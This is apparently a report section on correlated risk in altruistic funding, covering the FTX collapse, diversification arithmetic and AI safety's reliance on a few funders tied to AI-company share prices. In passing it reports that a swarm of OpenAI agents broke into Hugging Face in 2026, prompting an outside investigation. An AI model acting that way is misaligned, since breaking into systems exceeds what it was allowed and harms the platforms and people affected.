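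Open Philanthropy also recommended $753,162 for individual grantees who needed support to change careers, and made separate grants to organisations. Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy invited donors who could give at least six figures to contribute or to receive suitable applications. The deadline later moved from 21 January to 1 June.

No one seems to have published a full list of which projects closed, shrank or found other funding. The larger AI safety organisations named above survived, but they are the easiest to trace. Someone who had a small grant and went back to an ordinary job would probably leave no public record.

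### The second funder as diversification

Having a second large funder alongside Open Philanthropy seemed to make the movement safer. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Uncorrelated Bets*, someone from the charity Founders Pledge rejected the suggestion that grantmakers ignored hidden correlations. The commenter said that avoiding heavily correlated bets was an important reason Bankman-Fried set up the Future Fund instead of adding his money to Open Philanthropy's. Another commenter complained that too much of the movement's money came from technology and crypto, but also suggested that the movement should "seed the next 5 SBF's".

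The argument for a second funder was sound but incomplete. If one funder with a 10% chance of collapsing is replaced by two independent funders with the same risk, each paying for half, the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 1%, but there is an 18% chance of losing half. The expected loss is the same. In 2022 the movement lost one funder, and the other could still offer emergency grants.

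But the calculation assumes that the second funder takes over half of the existing work, and much of the Future Fund's money created new commitments. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets to make grants on its behalf, and thought it would otherwise have missed most of the opportunities they funded. It liked this system partly because the grantmakers covered its own "blind spots". They brought a wider range of judgements, but all their budgets came from the same source. Projects that only one of them had noticed were also less likely to have another funder who knew their work.

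Lightcone's decision to take FTX's money shows how a reasonable choice can increase this kind of dependence. A member of its team explained in a comment on the resignation letter that Lightcone had preferred Bankman-Fried's money to Open Philanthropy's, even though he seemed untrustworthy, partly because this left other funders with more to spend elsewhere and partly because Lightcone expected more independence. If many organisations reason this way, those that take the new funder's money will depend heavily on it, and the older funder will expand its other commitments and have less to spare if the new one collapses.

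Some people may also have depended on FTX without knowing it. The Future Fund had given $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants to other organisations. Open Philanthropy's call for applications covered people who expected a grant from an intermediary whose money was supposed to come from FTX. These people were in a similar position to Voyager customers who had never heard of Three Arrows.

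The two funders were not fully independent either. The fortune of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, came largely from Facebook, and shares in its parent company, Meta, lost about 64% of their value in 2022. Crypto prices and technology shares had risen together during the pandemic, and they fell together that year. Open Philanthropy therefore had less money when it had to consider the grantees that had lost their FTX funding, and its higher standard for grants also applied to organisations that had never taken money from FTX.

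## When joint failure matters to an altruist

An altruist could agree that a movement's projects tend to fail together and still see no reason to act on it. Expected values add up whatever the correlation. Two projects that each have a 10% chance of saving 100 lives save 20 lives in expectation, whether they are independent or always succeed or fail together. Correlation changes only the spread of possible results, and a donor who cares equally about every life has no obvious reason to mind the spread. A donor who picks a slightly worse project because it is uncorrelated with the others will save fewer people on average.

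The argument applies to a single donor's gifts too. In *When should altruists be financially risk averse*, Brian Tomasik points out that sparing ten animals is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times as pleased. He infers that someone giving to large charities should give everything to the one with the highest expected value, because splitting the money would send some of it to a worse charity. Snowden (2015) considers theories of rational choice that permit caution, but concludes that it is unjustified when the aim is altruistic, so a donor making a single gift should choose one charity.

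The objection depends on which version of expected utility theory one accepts, and *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) distinguishes two. In the first, the worth of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the value of its outcomes, so if value rises in proportion to lives saved, people should be exactly neutral about risk. The second requires only that a person's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency. Someone who obeys them acts as if maximising the average of some function of lives saved, but that function can curve in any way, so this version permits any degree of caution or recklessness. The axioms alone therefore cannot show that an altruist should ignore correlation. Some philosophers also doubt that the best gamble is the one with the highest expected utility, and *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* examines what those doubts imply for donors.

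Many altruists will still accept the premise that every life counts the same. Even then, correlation can change how many lives a movement should expect to save.

### Whether altruistic returns compound

*Uncorrelated Bets*, the Effective Altruism Forum post cited in the previous section, made its case for caution with an example from investing. Suppose one stock has a 95% chance of growing tenfold each year and a 5% chance of becoming worthless, while another is equally likely to hold its value or double. The first returns 9.5 times the money on average and the second 1.5 times. But an investor who puts everything into the first stock every year has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after a century. Because returns multiply from year to year, the post argued, even a small yearly chance of losing everything is likely to ruin the investor eventually. A movement that wants its resources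 to grow should therefore care whether its bets fail together.

A commenter replied that investors can reinvest what they win, but altruists mostly cannot. If a charity prevents a case of malaria, the patient benefits and the movement gets nothing to reinvest. Except for bets meant to increase the movement's own resources, this commenter saw nothing wrong with correlation and wanted only to maximise expected value. The answer was that people and reputation compound, because good people and a good name attract more of both, and money and influence follow. Another participant thought this might apply to most of the movement's decisions, because they affect its reputation, but doubted that organisations include the effect in their cost-benefit estimates.

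The reply about people and reputation is plausible, but compounding alone doesn't answer the linearity objection. The investor who stakes everything each year has the highest expected wealth, because the rare survivor of a hundred years has multiplied their money by 10¹⁰⁰. If every dollar did equal good, an altruist should accept near-certain bankruptcy for that chance. This sounds absurd partly because the dollars couldn't all do equal good, since most of them would have nothing left to buy. The Kelly criterion, the staking rule the post recommends, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it has steeply diminishing returns built in. An investor who kept a tenth of the money in the safer stock would typically still multiply their wealth more than sevenfold a year, and could never go bust.

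Compounding therefore gives altruists a reason to avoid joint failure only if returns diminish or if failures now leave fewer good bets later. But correlation can also matter to a movement that bets only once.

### How outcomes combine

The objection adds up successful projects. This works if each success does the same amount of good regardless of the others, as when charities treat different patients. In many cases the value of one success depends on what else succeeds. These three cases use invented numbers:

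| What the goal requires | Bets | Chance of reaching the goal if independent | If correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | Ten, each with a 10% chance of success | 65% | 55% |
| At least one safeguard holding | Three, each with a 10% chance of failure | 99.9% | 95% |
| Every part working | Three, each with a 90% chance of working | 73% | 90% |

In the first case, suppose ten teams are looking for the same vaccine, each with a 10% chance of finding it, and a second success adds almost nothing. If the teams are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance of a common shock that makes every team fail. Each team's overall chance stays at 10% if it has a one-in-seven chance of succeeding when the shock doesn't happen. The chance of at least one success is then 0.7 × (1 − (6/7)¹⁰), or 55%. The expected number of successes is one either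 way, but the shock makes successes more likely to come together, so more of them are redundant.

Ten independent teams with a 7.7% chance each would do equally well, so a movement that needs only one success should be willing to give up almost a quarter of each team's chance to avoid the shock. Tomasik gives a similar example. Two altruists are choosing start-ups, each with a 3% chance of paying an altruist $10 million, and money beyond the first $10 million is worth much less. Their expected earnings are the same whether or not they join the same company, but the chance that at least one of them gets rich is 3% if they do and 5.9% if they join unrelated companies.

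The second case uses the three safeguards from the discussion of mortgage securities, but now half of each one's failures come from a shared cause that has a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of harm is therefore about 5%, the same as with three independent safeguards that each failed 37% of the time. Halving the chance of the shared cause would halve the chance of harm, while halving all other failures would barely change it. Adding a fourth safeguard that was unaffected by the shared cause and failed 10% of the time would cut the chance of harm to 0.5%.

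With both the safeguards and the vaccine teams, one success is enough, but correlation does far more damage to the safeguards because they are reliable. Ten teams that are each unlikely to succeed will often all fail independently, but three good safeguards almost never will, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from weaknesses they share. Anyone who hopes that several AI safety techniques will make up for one another's failures is relying on joint failure being rare, and should want to know whether the techniques have weaknesses in common.

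In the third case, correlation helps. A safety standard for AI might need a reliable test, a law that requires it and a regulator with enough staff to enforce it. If each has a 90% chance of being in place and they are independent, all three are in place 73% of the time. If they succeed and fail together, the figure is 90%. On average 2.7 of the three parts are in place either way, but when they fail independently, those in place are more often wasted because another is missing. Similarly, a project that needs three funders, each with an independent 10% chance of withdrawing, would be safer with a single funder who paid for everything and had the same 10% risk.

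Real movements contain both structures. Suppose a movement has two projects, either of which would be enough, and each project needs three payments. Each funder has a 90% chance of paying. If six independent funders make one payment each, at least one project succeeds 93% of the time. If one funder pays for everything, the figure is 90%. If each project has its own single funder, it is 99%. So it is best if the parts of each project fail together but the projects fail independently.

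Some grantmakers look for projects that gain value when others fail. In the Forum discussion, the commenter from Founders Pledge said that its climate work seeks such negatively correlated bets because the damage from warming is not linear. For example, removing carbon from the air matters more if efforts to reduce emissions go badly. Another participant asked what belief all the fund's investments shared. The fund's stated goal was net-zero emissions, so the participant suggested that helping people adapt, perhaps with cheap air conditioning, would be a different kind of bet. The Founders Pledge commenter agreed that adaptation could be a useful addition but doubted that it was particularly neglected.

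### Diminishing returns to money

Donors who invest before giving face the same question about their money. In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, Christiano rejects his own knee-jerk response, which is that donors who provide a tiny part of a cause's budget can take large risks because doubling their gifts would do twice as much good. He rejects it because donors tend to lose money at the same time, as the first section explained. Two investors whose portfolios have the same expected return but are not perfectly correlated would both reduce their risk by swapping halves, so in an efficient market all investors would end up with much the same risks. He also estimates that people who are 50% richer tend to give about 50% more. Tomasik cites figures from the 2008–09 crash, when the market fell by 38%, donations to Yale fell by 28% and individual donations to MIT fell by 32%.

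A donor who loses money in a crash has less to give when charities need it most. *Uncorrelated investments for altruists* therefore recommends investments that are uncorrelated with the market. How much this matters depends on how quickly extra donations become less valuable as the cause's total funding grows.

Tomasik guesses that $1 billion would be worth only about 300 to 500 times as much to him as $1 million, because it took him years to find a few exceptional charities with budgets of around $1 million. If it were worth 400 times as much, he would be indifferent between a certain $1 million and a 1-in-400 chance of $1 billion, although the gamble pays $2.5 million on average.

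Such estimates bear on the previous section's choice between one funder with a 10% chance of collapse and two independent funders who each pay half. The expected good depends on what half the budget can achieve:

| Good done with half the budget, as a share of the good done with all of it | Expected good with one funder | With two independent funders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the work needs the full amount) | 90% | 81% |
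| 50% (returns do not diminish) | 90% | 90% |
| 55% (close to Tomasik's guess, drawn as a smooth curve) | 90% | 91% |
| 71% (good rises with the square root of money) | 90% | 94% |
| 90% (most of the value comes early) | 90% | 97% |

If Tomasik is right about the curve, a second funder adds only about one percentage point. His guess concerned one donor's fortune, so applying it to a whole movement is a stretch. Still, it suggests that mild diminishing returns are a weak reason to fear joint failure.

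He thinks returns diminish much faster for small, new charities. The first money determines whether a project starts, and the first few employees may be much better qualified than later ones. Charities can't grow instantly, so they would take a long time to use a windfall of millions. He thinks caution is rational for such a charity if it has only a few possible funders. A young field made up of such charities would have more to lose if its funders failed together. Christiano makes a related distinction between the short and long run. If a donor has thought of only one good use for $1 million, a second million would be worth much less than the first if the donor had to spend it immediately, but the drop would be smaller if the donor had time to look for other uses.

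Neither writer concludes that altruists should invest like cautious savers. Christiano considers a logarithmic curve fairly conservative for altruistic projects, and it is steeper than any of Tomasik's figures imply. Even with that curve, he recommends shares over safer investments because their extra return has historically been so large.

A commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a Forum essay arguing for more caution, gave another reason to take risks. The rural poor are also supported by their own governments, foreign aid and subsistence farming, which provides about half the calories eaten in rural Africa. Each of these probably fluctuates less from year to year than a typical portfolio of shares and bonds. A market crash that halved donations would therefore remove much less than half of what poor farmers live on, whereas a cause that depended almost entirely on donors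 would lose nearly half its funding.

Money can also be worth more at some times than at others. Christiano suggests that vegan outreach does the most good when the meat industry is doing well, so its supporters have reason to want more money then. But if they all made the same investment and went broke whenever McDonald's folded, money for their cause would become scarce, and therefore more valuable. An investment that protects one donor can become a shared risk if every donor buys it, much as LTCM's trades became more dangerous as other firms copied them.

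### The capacity to try again

A movement can lose more in a joint failure than the projects that failed, because it also loses the organisations that would have trained staff, raised money and founded replacements. Suppose a movement has ten organisations, each with a 10% chance of closing each year. If they close independently, an average of one closes each year and the survivors can replace it. The chance that all ten close in the same year is one in ten billion. If they always close together, there is a 10% chance each year that none is left to rebuild the movement.

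In both cases the movement expects to lose one organisation in the first year. Over ten years, however, it can expect 100 organisation-years of work if closures are independent and only about 65 if they happen together. That difference should matter even to an altruist who values every organisation-year equally. Joint failure is worse here because survivors can replace organisations that close separately. Without replacement, the expected total would be about 65 in both cases.

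The model exaggerates the loss if newcomers would revive the cause. If a new group always appeared after one empty year and rebuilt the ten organisations, the movement would be active in about 91% of years over the long run. The harm from joint failure therefore depends on how hard it is to start again. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy could still offer emergency grants, and many skilled people remained. A field that lost both its money and its experienced staff would take longer to recover.

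Another commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets* thought the compounding argument failed, but gave a reason to keep organisations open even if they don't look like the best choice today. Suppose a donor has $1 million to give this year and another $1 million next year. Charity X reliably does 10 units of good per million. Charity Y does 8 this year, and by next year the donor will know whether its true figure is 16 or 0, which are equally likely. If Y closes without a grant this year, giving to X twice yields 20 units. Giving to Y first and then to whichever charity looks better yields an average of 8 + ½ × 16 + ½ × 10, or 21. A shock that closes many small charities at once removes many chances to switch to one that turns out to be better. The commenter added that refusing to fund Y could discourage others from founding similar charities.

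Donors can also lose motivation. Snowden rejects caution in a single gift but concludes that avoiding risk in the short term may be a reasonable way for donors to stay motivated to give later. In his model, the purpose of this caution is to increase the total good a donor does over a lifetime, much as it is for the grant to Charity Y.

### Aversion to having made no difference

Some donors instead diversify because they would hate to find out that they had achieved nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and is choosing between a charity that distributes malaria nets and one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, and that the nets are slightly better in expectation. If he gives everything to one charity, there is a 50% chance that he does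 no good. If he splits the money, the chance may be only 25%.

Greaves and colleagues call this attitude difference-making risk aversion, and argue that it can conflict with benevolence, by which they mean wanting the world to be better. One of their examples uses a coin toss. Here is a version with numbers filled in, showing how good the world would be:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
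| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

A leaves the world with an equal chance of 10 or 20, and B leaves it with an equal chance of 10 or 21, so someone who cares only about the world should choose B. However, A adds 10 whatever happens, whereas B adds either nothing or 21, so a donor who is cautious enough about their own contribution will choose A.

B does its good when the world would otherwise be at its worst, much as Treasury bonds rose when shares crashed in early 2020. People who are averse to having made no difference can therefore avoid the bets that best protect a movement against joint failure. A project that prepares for an unlikely disaster will probably achieve nothing, and its founders may find that hard to accept even if the movement badly needs someone to do it.

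The same attitude can make two people worse off as a team. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and the two risky projects are perfectly anticorrelated, so exactly one succeeds. Suppose the harm equals half a life and each man values his own result by its square root. Each prefers the safe project, since √1.5 is about 1.22 and the risky project is worth an average of 1. Together they do the equivalent of saving three lives, but two risky projects would certainly have saved four.

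*Better difference-making views* sympathises with this caution but rejects its standard form, because that form gives special status to doing nothing, could discourage almost any action since almost any action might backfire, and can make people reluctant to change plans. One alternative is to rank each option's outcomes from worst to best, then compare the worst with the worst and the best with the best. In the coin example, doing nothing becomes 0 and 10, A becomes 10 and 20, and B becomes 10 and 21, so B wins. The essay concedes that this gives up part of the original appeal, which was to ask what an action changes in the situation that actually arises.

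A donor could instead be averse to the movement as a whole achieving nothing. Mustafa could have this concern and still give his whole $1,000 to one charity, as long as other donors support different ones. To help prevent joint failure, he would need to know where the others were giving and what could make the charities fail together.

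## Dependence of AI safety work on a few funders and on AI company values

A large funder's failure does the most damage in a field that would struggle to start again. AI safety depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which probably supplied between half and three-quarters of the field's philanthropic money in 2025. Other donors are arriving, but much of their wealth is in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI systems many safety researchers study. If AI companies lost much of their value, several funders might have to cut their budgets at once.

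### Who pays for AI safety work

Most of the sums below are best guesses based on grant databases, announcements and job advertisements. Some 2026 figures are doubled half-year totals.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
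| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, financed by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, new in 2026 | $0 | $20 million |
| Manifund, an open platform for small grants | $6 million | $6 million |
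| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | $0 | $4 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 74% of the 2025 total and 56% of the 2026 total. Adding the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (around $10 million a year) and the Long-Term Future Fund (around $3 million a year) would barely change these shares. The rows overlap a little because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot and some funds make grants through Manifund.

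The $1 billion figure for Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding in 2026 looks too high. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), and roughly half of this is going to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends (TNW, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*). The other $1 billion has to cover AI safety, farm animal welfare, scientific research and everything else that Coefficient Giving supports. If AI safety gets $600 million, Coefficient Giving's share of the field falls to about 43%.

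The figure for 2025 could be too high or too low. It leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish, but includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The total may also miss some donors. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, when Coefficient Giving was spending less than it did in 2025. If the true total for 2025 was $750 million, Coefficient Giving's share was 53%. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours also estimated early in 2025 that the field received more than half of its philanthropic money from Coefficient Giving, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it.

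These figures exclude spending by governments and by AI companies, which employ many safety researchers. Including it would shrink Coefficient Giving's share, but neither governments nor companies could easily replace Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies regulating themselves. Company safety teams also depend on the companies' finances. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, $69.8 billion of it due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It also has $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments, so it is in no immediate difficulty. But a company with obligations this large that ran short of money would have to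 cut spending it had not already committed to, which could include safety research.

The number of funders in the table gives a misleading impression of how diversified the field is. The effective number of bets from the first section has a version for unequal stakes. Let h be the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total, and r the correlation between any two funders' fortunes. If all the funders are equally risky, the effective number of funders is:

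1 / (h + r(1 − h))

If the funders are independent, this gives 1.8 for 2025. For 2026, it gives 2.6 using the table's figures and 3.4 if Coefficient Giving spends only $600 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between funders, the 2025 figure falls to 1.3 and both 2026 figures fall to about 1.5. New funders therefore add much less protection if their fortunes rise and fall with those of existing funders.

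### Where the money comes from

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away so far. In 2025 the organization directed over $1 billion (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). More than $200 million of that came from other donors, Tuna says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so the couple still supplied about four-fifths. Tuna adds that they are approaching a "spend-down rate", the pace at which their gifts would eventually use up the fortune. Much of any further growth would therefore have to come from other donors.

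The couple's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent, Meta, now spends heavily on AI. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, lists Meta with Google and Nvidia among the companies whose shares have suffered from doubts about AI spending. How much this matters to the couple's fortune depends on how many Meta shares they still own.

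Several of the funders are also linked more directly to AI company values. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures) among the other participants. Four of the nine funders in the table are therefore early Anthropic investors or get money from one. Lightcone Commons, whose initial money comes partly from Tallinn and Moskovitz, is a fifth. Some investors may have since sold or given away their shares, but any shares they kept have multiplied in value and could now make up a large part of the wealth of the less rich investors. LTCM and its imitators had similarly overlapping investments, although the Anthropic investors may have bought in because they cared about AI safety, not because they were copying each other.

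The new money is even more concentrated. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May, according to *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches its employees' donations. Ransohoff put the combined philanthropic assets at roughly $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that would amount to about $37 billion a year.

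Berger's widely reported figure of about $40 billion a year is essentially the same estimate. He told Smith that it assumed donors would spend as fast as Ransohoff had modelled. He also said Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" what would happen, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices. The estimate covers giving to every cause, not just AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, planned to give away at least $1 billion in 2026, but only about a quarter of that is likely to go to its work on AI resilience, which includes AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

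### The claim that scrutiny depends on share prices

TNW calls independent scrutiny of AI companies "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", comparing it to a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. TNW argues that if AI shares fall, there will be less money for examining AI companies just when the case for examining them is getting stronger.

The claim is TNW's own. Berger does not discuss a fall in AI shares in the Semafor interview. In Ransohoff's model, annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out a larger share, and TNW reasons that an estimate that can rise so far can also fall. The arithmetic is sound. Doubling the assets alone would raise annual giving to $74 billion, and the rest of the increase would come from donors giving a larger percentage. If the assets lost half their value and donors cut their giving from 10% to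 5% of what remained, annual giving would fall by three-quarters, to about $9 billion.

TNW's main example is Redwood Research, which was funded with the older money. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood and another outside organisation, METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. This is good evidence that independent scrutiny relies on philanthropy, but the grant was made before either company's shares were on the stock market.

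AI wealth is also so large that a crash could leave the field richer than it is now. Suppose donors with new AI fortunes add $2 billion a year to a field that otherwise receives $1.5 billion. If their shares then lose half their value and the donors keep giving the same percentage of their wealth, the field's funding drops from $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion. That is still $1 billion more than before the new donors arrived, but organisations that had expanded to use all the money would face a 29% cut. The danger comes from commitments made while prices were high, as it did for the Future Fund's grantees.

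Some donors are already making commitments based on this money. Coefficient Giving announced in July that it would give $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, up from a planned $175 million. It called this a possible one-off surge, and wrote that much of the funding it expected in future depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". Both organisations have also lowered the cost-effectiveness they require of a grant, GiveWell from eight times its benchmark to six. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce the supply of both malaria nets and AI safety researchers, which are otherwise unrelated.

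The harm done by a fall in AI shares would also depend on its cause. If they fell because of an accident or a hacking scandal, the need for scrutiny would be greater and TNW's worry would be justified. If they fell because AI progress had slowed, the need might be less urgent, and the loss of money would do less harm. If investors merely decided that a company had overpaid for its computers, its systems would be no less dangerous than before.

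Donors can also weaken scrutiny without giving less. Critics of the expected windfall, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, fear that people who made their money at Anthropic will prefer technical research to campaigns against the industry. Berger rejects the idea that his organisation is the "Anthropic Foundation". A group funded by Anthropic's shareholders that published a damaging report about the company would reduce its funders' wealth, even if none of them objected.

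### The listings and the share prices

Only one of the two companies had gone public by early December 2026. OpenAI filed for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", Garfinkle (2026) reported in September in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The company now aims to list in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after it sold them at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised but not yet issued, compared with the $2 trillion people had been discussing in early October. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. The table applies the same calculation to prices from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock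 Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026) and, for December, from the German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

| Date | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| 25 November | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $144 billion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $163 billion |

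The pledge's value rose by about $64 billion between 25 November and 3 December, about 35 times what philanthropists were expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026. The pledge had been worth less than $40 billion at Anthropic's February valuation. A charity that based a five-year budget on any of these figures could be badly wrong.

The founders cannot yet turn most of this into donations. They and other large shareholders have agreed not to sell for up to 365 days after the listing, and most other existing holders for up to 180 days, which runs to the middle of May 2027. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. When the restrictions end, many people with similar reasons to sell will be able to sell at the same time. The founders' pledge alone covers about 1.35 billion shares, more than the 980 million that Anthropic sold in its listing,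 so they would probably have to sell gradually to avoid pushing down the price. The founders may also change their minds, because their pledges are voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches some employees' gifts at up to three to one. Several sources of money therefore depend on Anthropic's share price. If the price halves and an employee responds by giving half as many shares, the dollar value of the gift falls by 75%, and a proportional match would fall by the same percentage.

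Bad news about OpenAI may also hurt Anthropic, even though the two companies are rivals. On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Anthropic's shares, which had closed at a record that day, fell 3.2% in overnight trading. *Anthropic Aktie* notes that Nvidia fell by almost 5% and Nasdaq 100 futures by more than 2%. Anthropic may have fallen less than Nvidia because investors thought it would gain customers from OpenAI. Anthropic's shares had also risen by about 32% in a week, so some holders may have been taking profits. One night is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors reacted to doubts about the whole industry.

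The companies are also tied together by ownership and trade. Amazon and Google each own Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies bought more in a $26 billion private sale. Nvidia and Oracle rely on OpenAI as a major customer, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI has also lowered the valuation it is asking investors to accept, from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion. That reduces the value of the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake by $39 billion, more than Ransohoff's estimate of a whole year's giving, though the stake would still be worth far more than it was in May.

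### What happens when a large funder disappears

The JEHT Foundation funded work on criminal justice, juvenile justice and fair elections in the United States. Its money came from Jeanne Levy-Church and Kenneth Levy-Church, whose investments Bernard Madoff managed. Within days of Madoff's arrest for fraud in December 2008, the foundation stopped making grants and announced that it would close at the end of January. Its grantees had to look for other donors during a financial crisis, when many donors had also lost money. The Picower Foundation, which had reported assets of around $1 billion, stopped making grants at the same time and for the same reason. Barbara Picower, who had run it, started a new foundation in 2011, too late for an organisation with six months of reserves.

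The American government's cuts to foreign aid were much larger. In January 2025 it froze most aid and ordered organisations to stop work it was already paying for. On 10 March Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, announced that 83% of the programmes of USAID, the government's main aid agency, were being cancelled, or about 5,200 contracts. Former USAID staff listed especially cost-effective programmes, and private donors gave more than $100 million over the following months to keep roughly 80 of them going. These were less than 2% of the cancelled contracts, and the donations were well under 1% of the roughly $40 billion that USAID had managed in a year.

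Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's charities came a year and a half after the freeze. Coefficient Giving did not give the cuts as a reason or set out to restore the cancelled programmes. The $1 billion is about 2.5% of USAID's former annual budget. Private donors can rescue some of the best work when a dominant funder leaves, but these sums suggest that they cannot replace most of the money quickly.

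Replacing a major funder would take less money in AI safety because the field is small. If Coefficient Giving stopped paying for it, the gap would be between $400 million and $1 billion a year. A single Anthropic founder's pledge, worth $16 billion at the offer price, could cover $1 billion a year for well over a decade. But a founder might not be able to do this in time, because the founders cannot yet sell most of their shares and would need staff who could judge hundreds of projects.

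### How far foundations smoothed the losses of 2008

Most foundations that lost money in 2008 kept operating, and their grants fell much less than their assets. The Foundation Center found that American foundations' assets fell by about 17% in 2008. Their giving rose slightly that year and fell by only about 2% in 2009.

This was partly because American private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their average assets each year and have until the end of the following year to do it, so a fall in share prices takes time to affect grantees. Many foundations also had multi-year commitments to honour, and they could pay out more than the minimum.

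Living donors seem to keep their giving less steady than foundations do. Individual donations to MIT fell by 32% in the same crash. AI safety now gets most of its money from living donors, although some of them give through Coefficient Giving. Owning many kinds of assets also helped foundations cope with a 17% loss, but the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly in one company, whose value could fall much further.

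A fund can limit the effect by basing its payments on an average of past values. Suppose a foundation gives away 10% of its average assets over the last three years, and its assets fall from $10 billion to $5 billion and stay there. If we ignore the effect of the grants on its assets, it gives $1 billion before the fall, then $833 million, $667 million and $500 million. The grantees still lose half of this funding, but they have three years to adjust.

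### Whether a funder's exit resembles a run

Unlike customers in a bank run, funders gain nothing by leaving before the others. A foundation that stops supporting a laboratory cannot recover what the laboratory has already spent. Repayment claims like those after FTX's bankruptcy are an exception, but they come from creditors, not donors.

Ordinary grants also end on different dates. Suppose a funder supports 30 organisations with three-year grants, and ten of the grants expire each year. If it stops making new grants but honours the old ones, ten organisations lose their funding in each of the next three years. With one-year grants, all 30 would lose it within a year. If the funder cancels its existing grants, all 30 lose their funding at once.

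JEHT, the Future Fund and USAID all stopped or cancelled payments that grantees were counting on, so their failures were almost as sudden as a bank run. The money behind JEHT and the Future Fund was gone, while the American government still had the money and chose not to spend it. A multi-year grant therefore protects an organisation against a funder that loses interest or whose wealth shrinks moderately, but gives little protection against one that collapses. A grantee would need to know whether the money for later years is already set aside.

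Employees are more like bank customers, because those who leave a struggling organisation early can apply for the few open jobs before dozens of former colleagues do. The most sought-after researchers can leave first, as the largest customers of Celsius did, and losing them makes it harder to persuade another funder to step in. AI companies would probably hire many of these researchers, unless the companies were cutting jobs because of the same fall in value. An organisation could lose much of its ability to do research while it still had a year of funding left.

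### Several large funders or one expert funder

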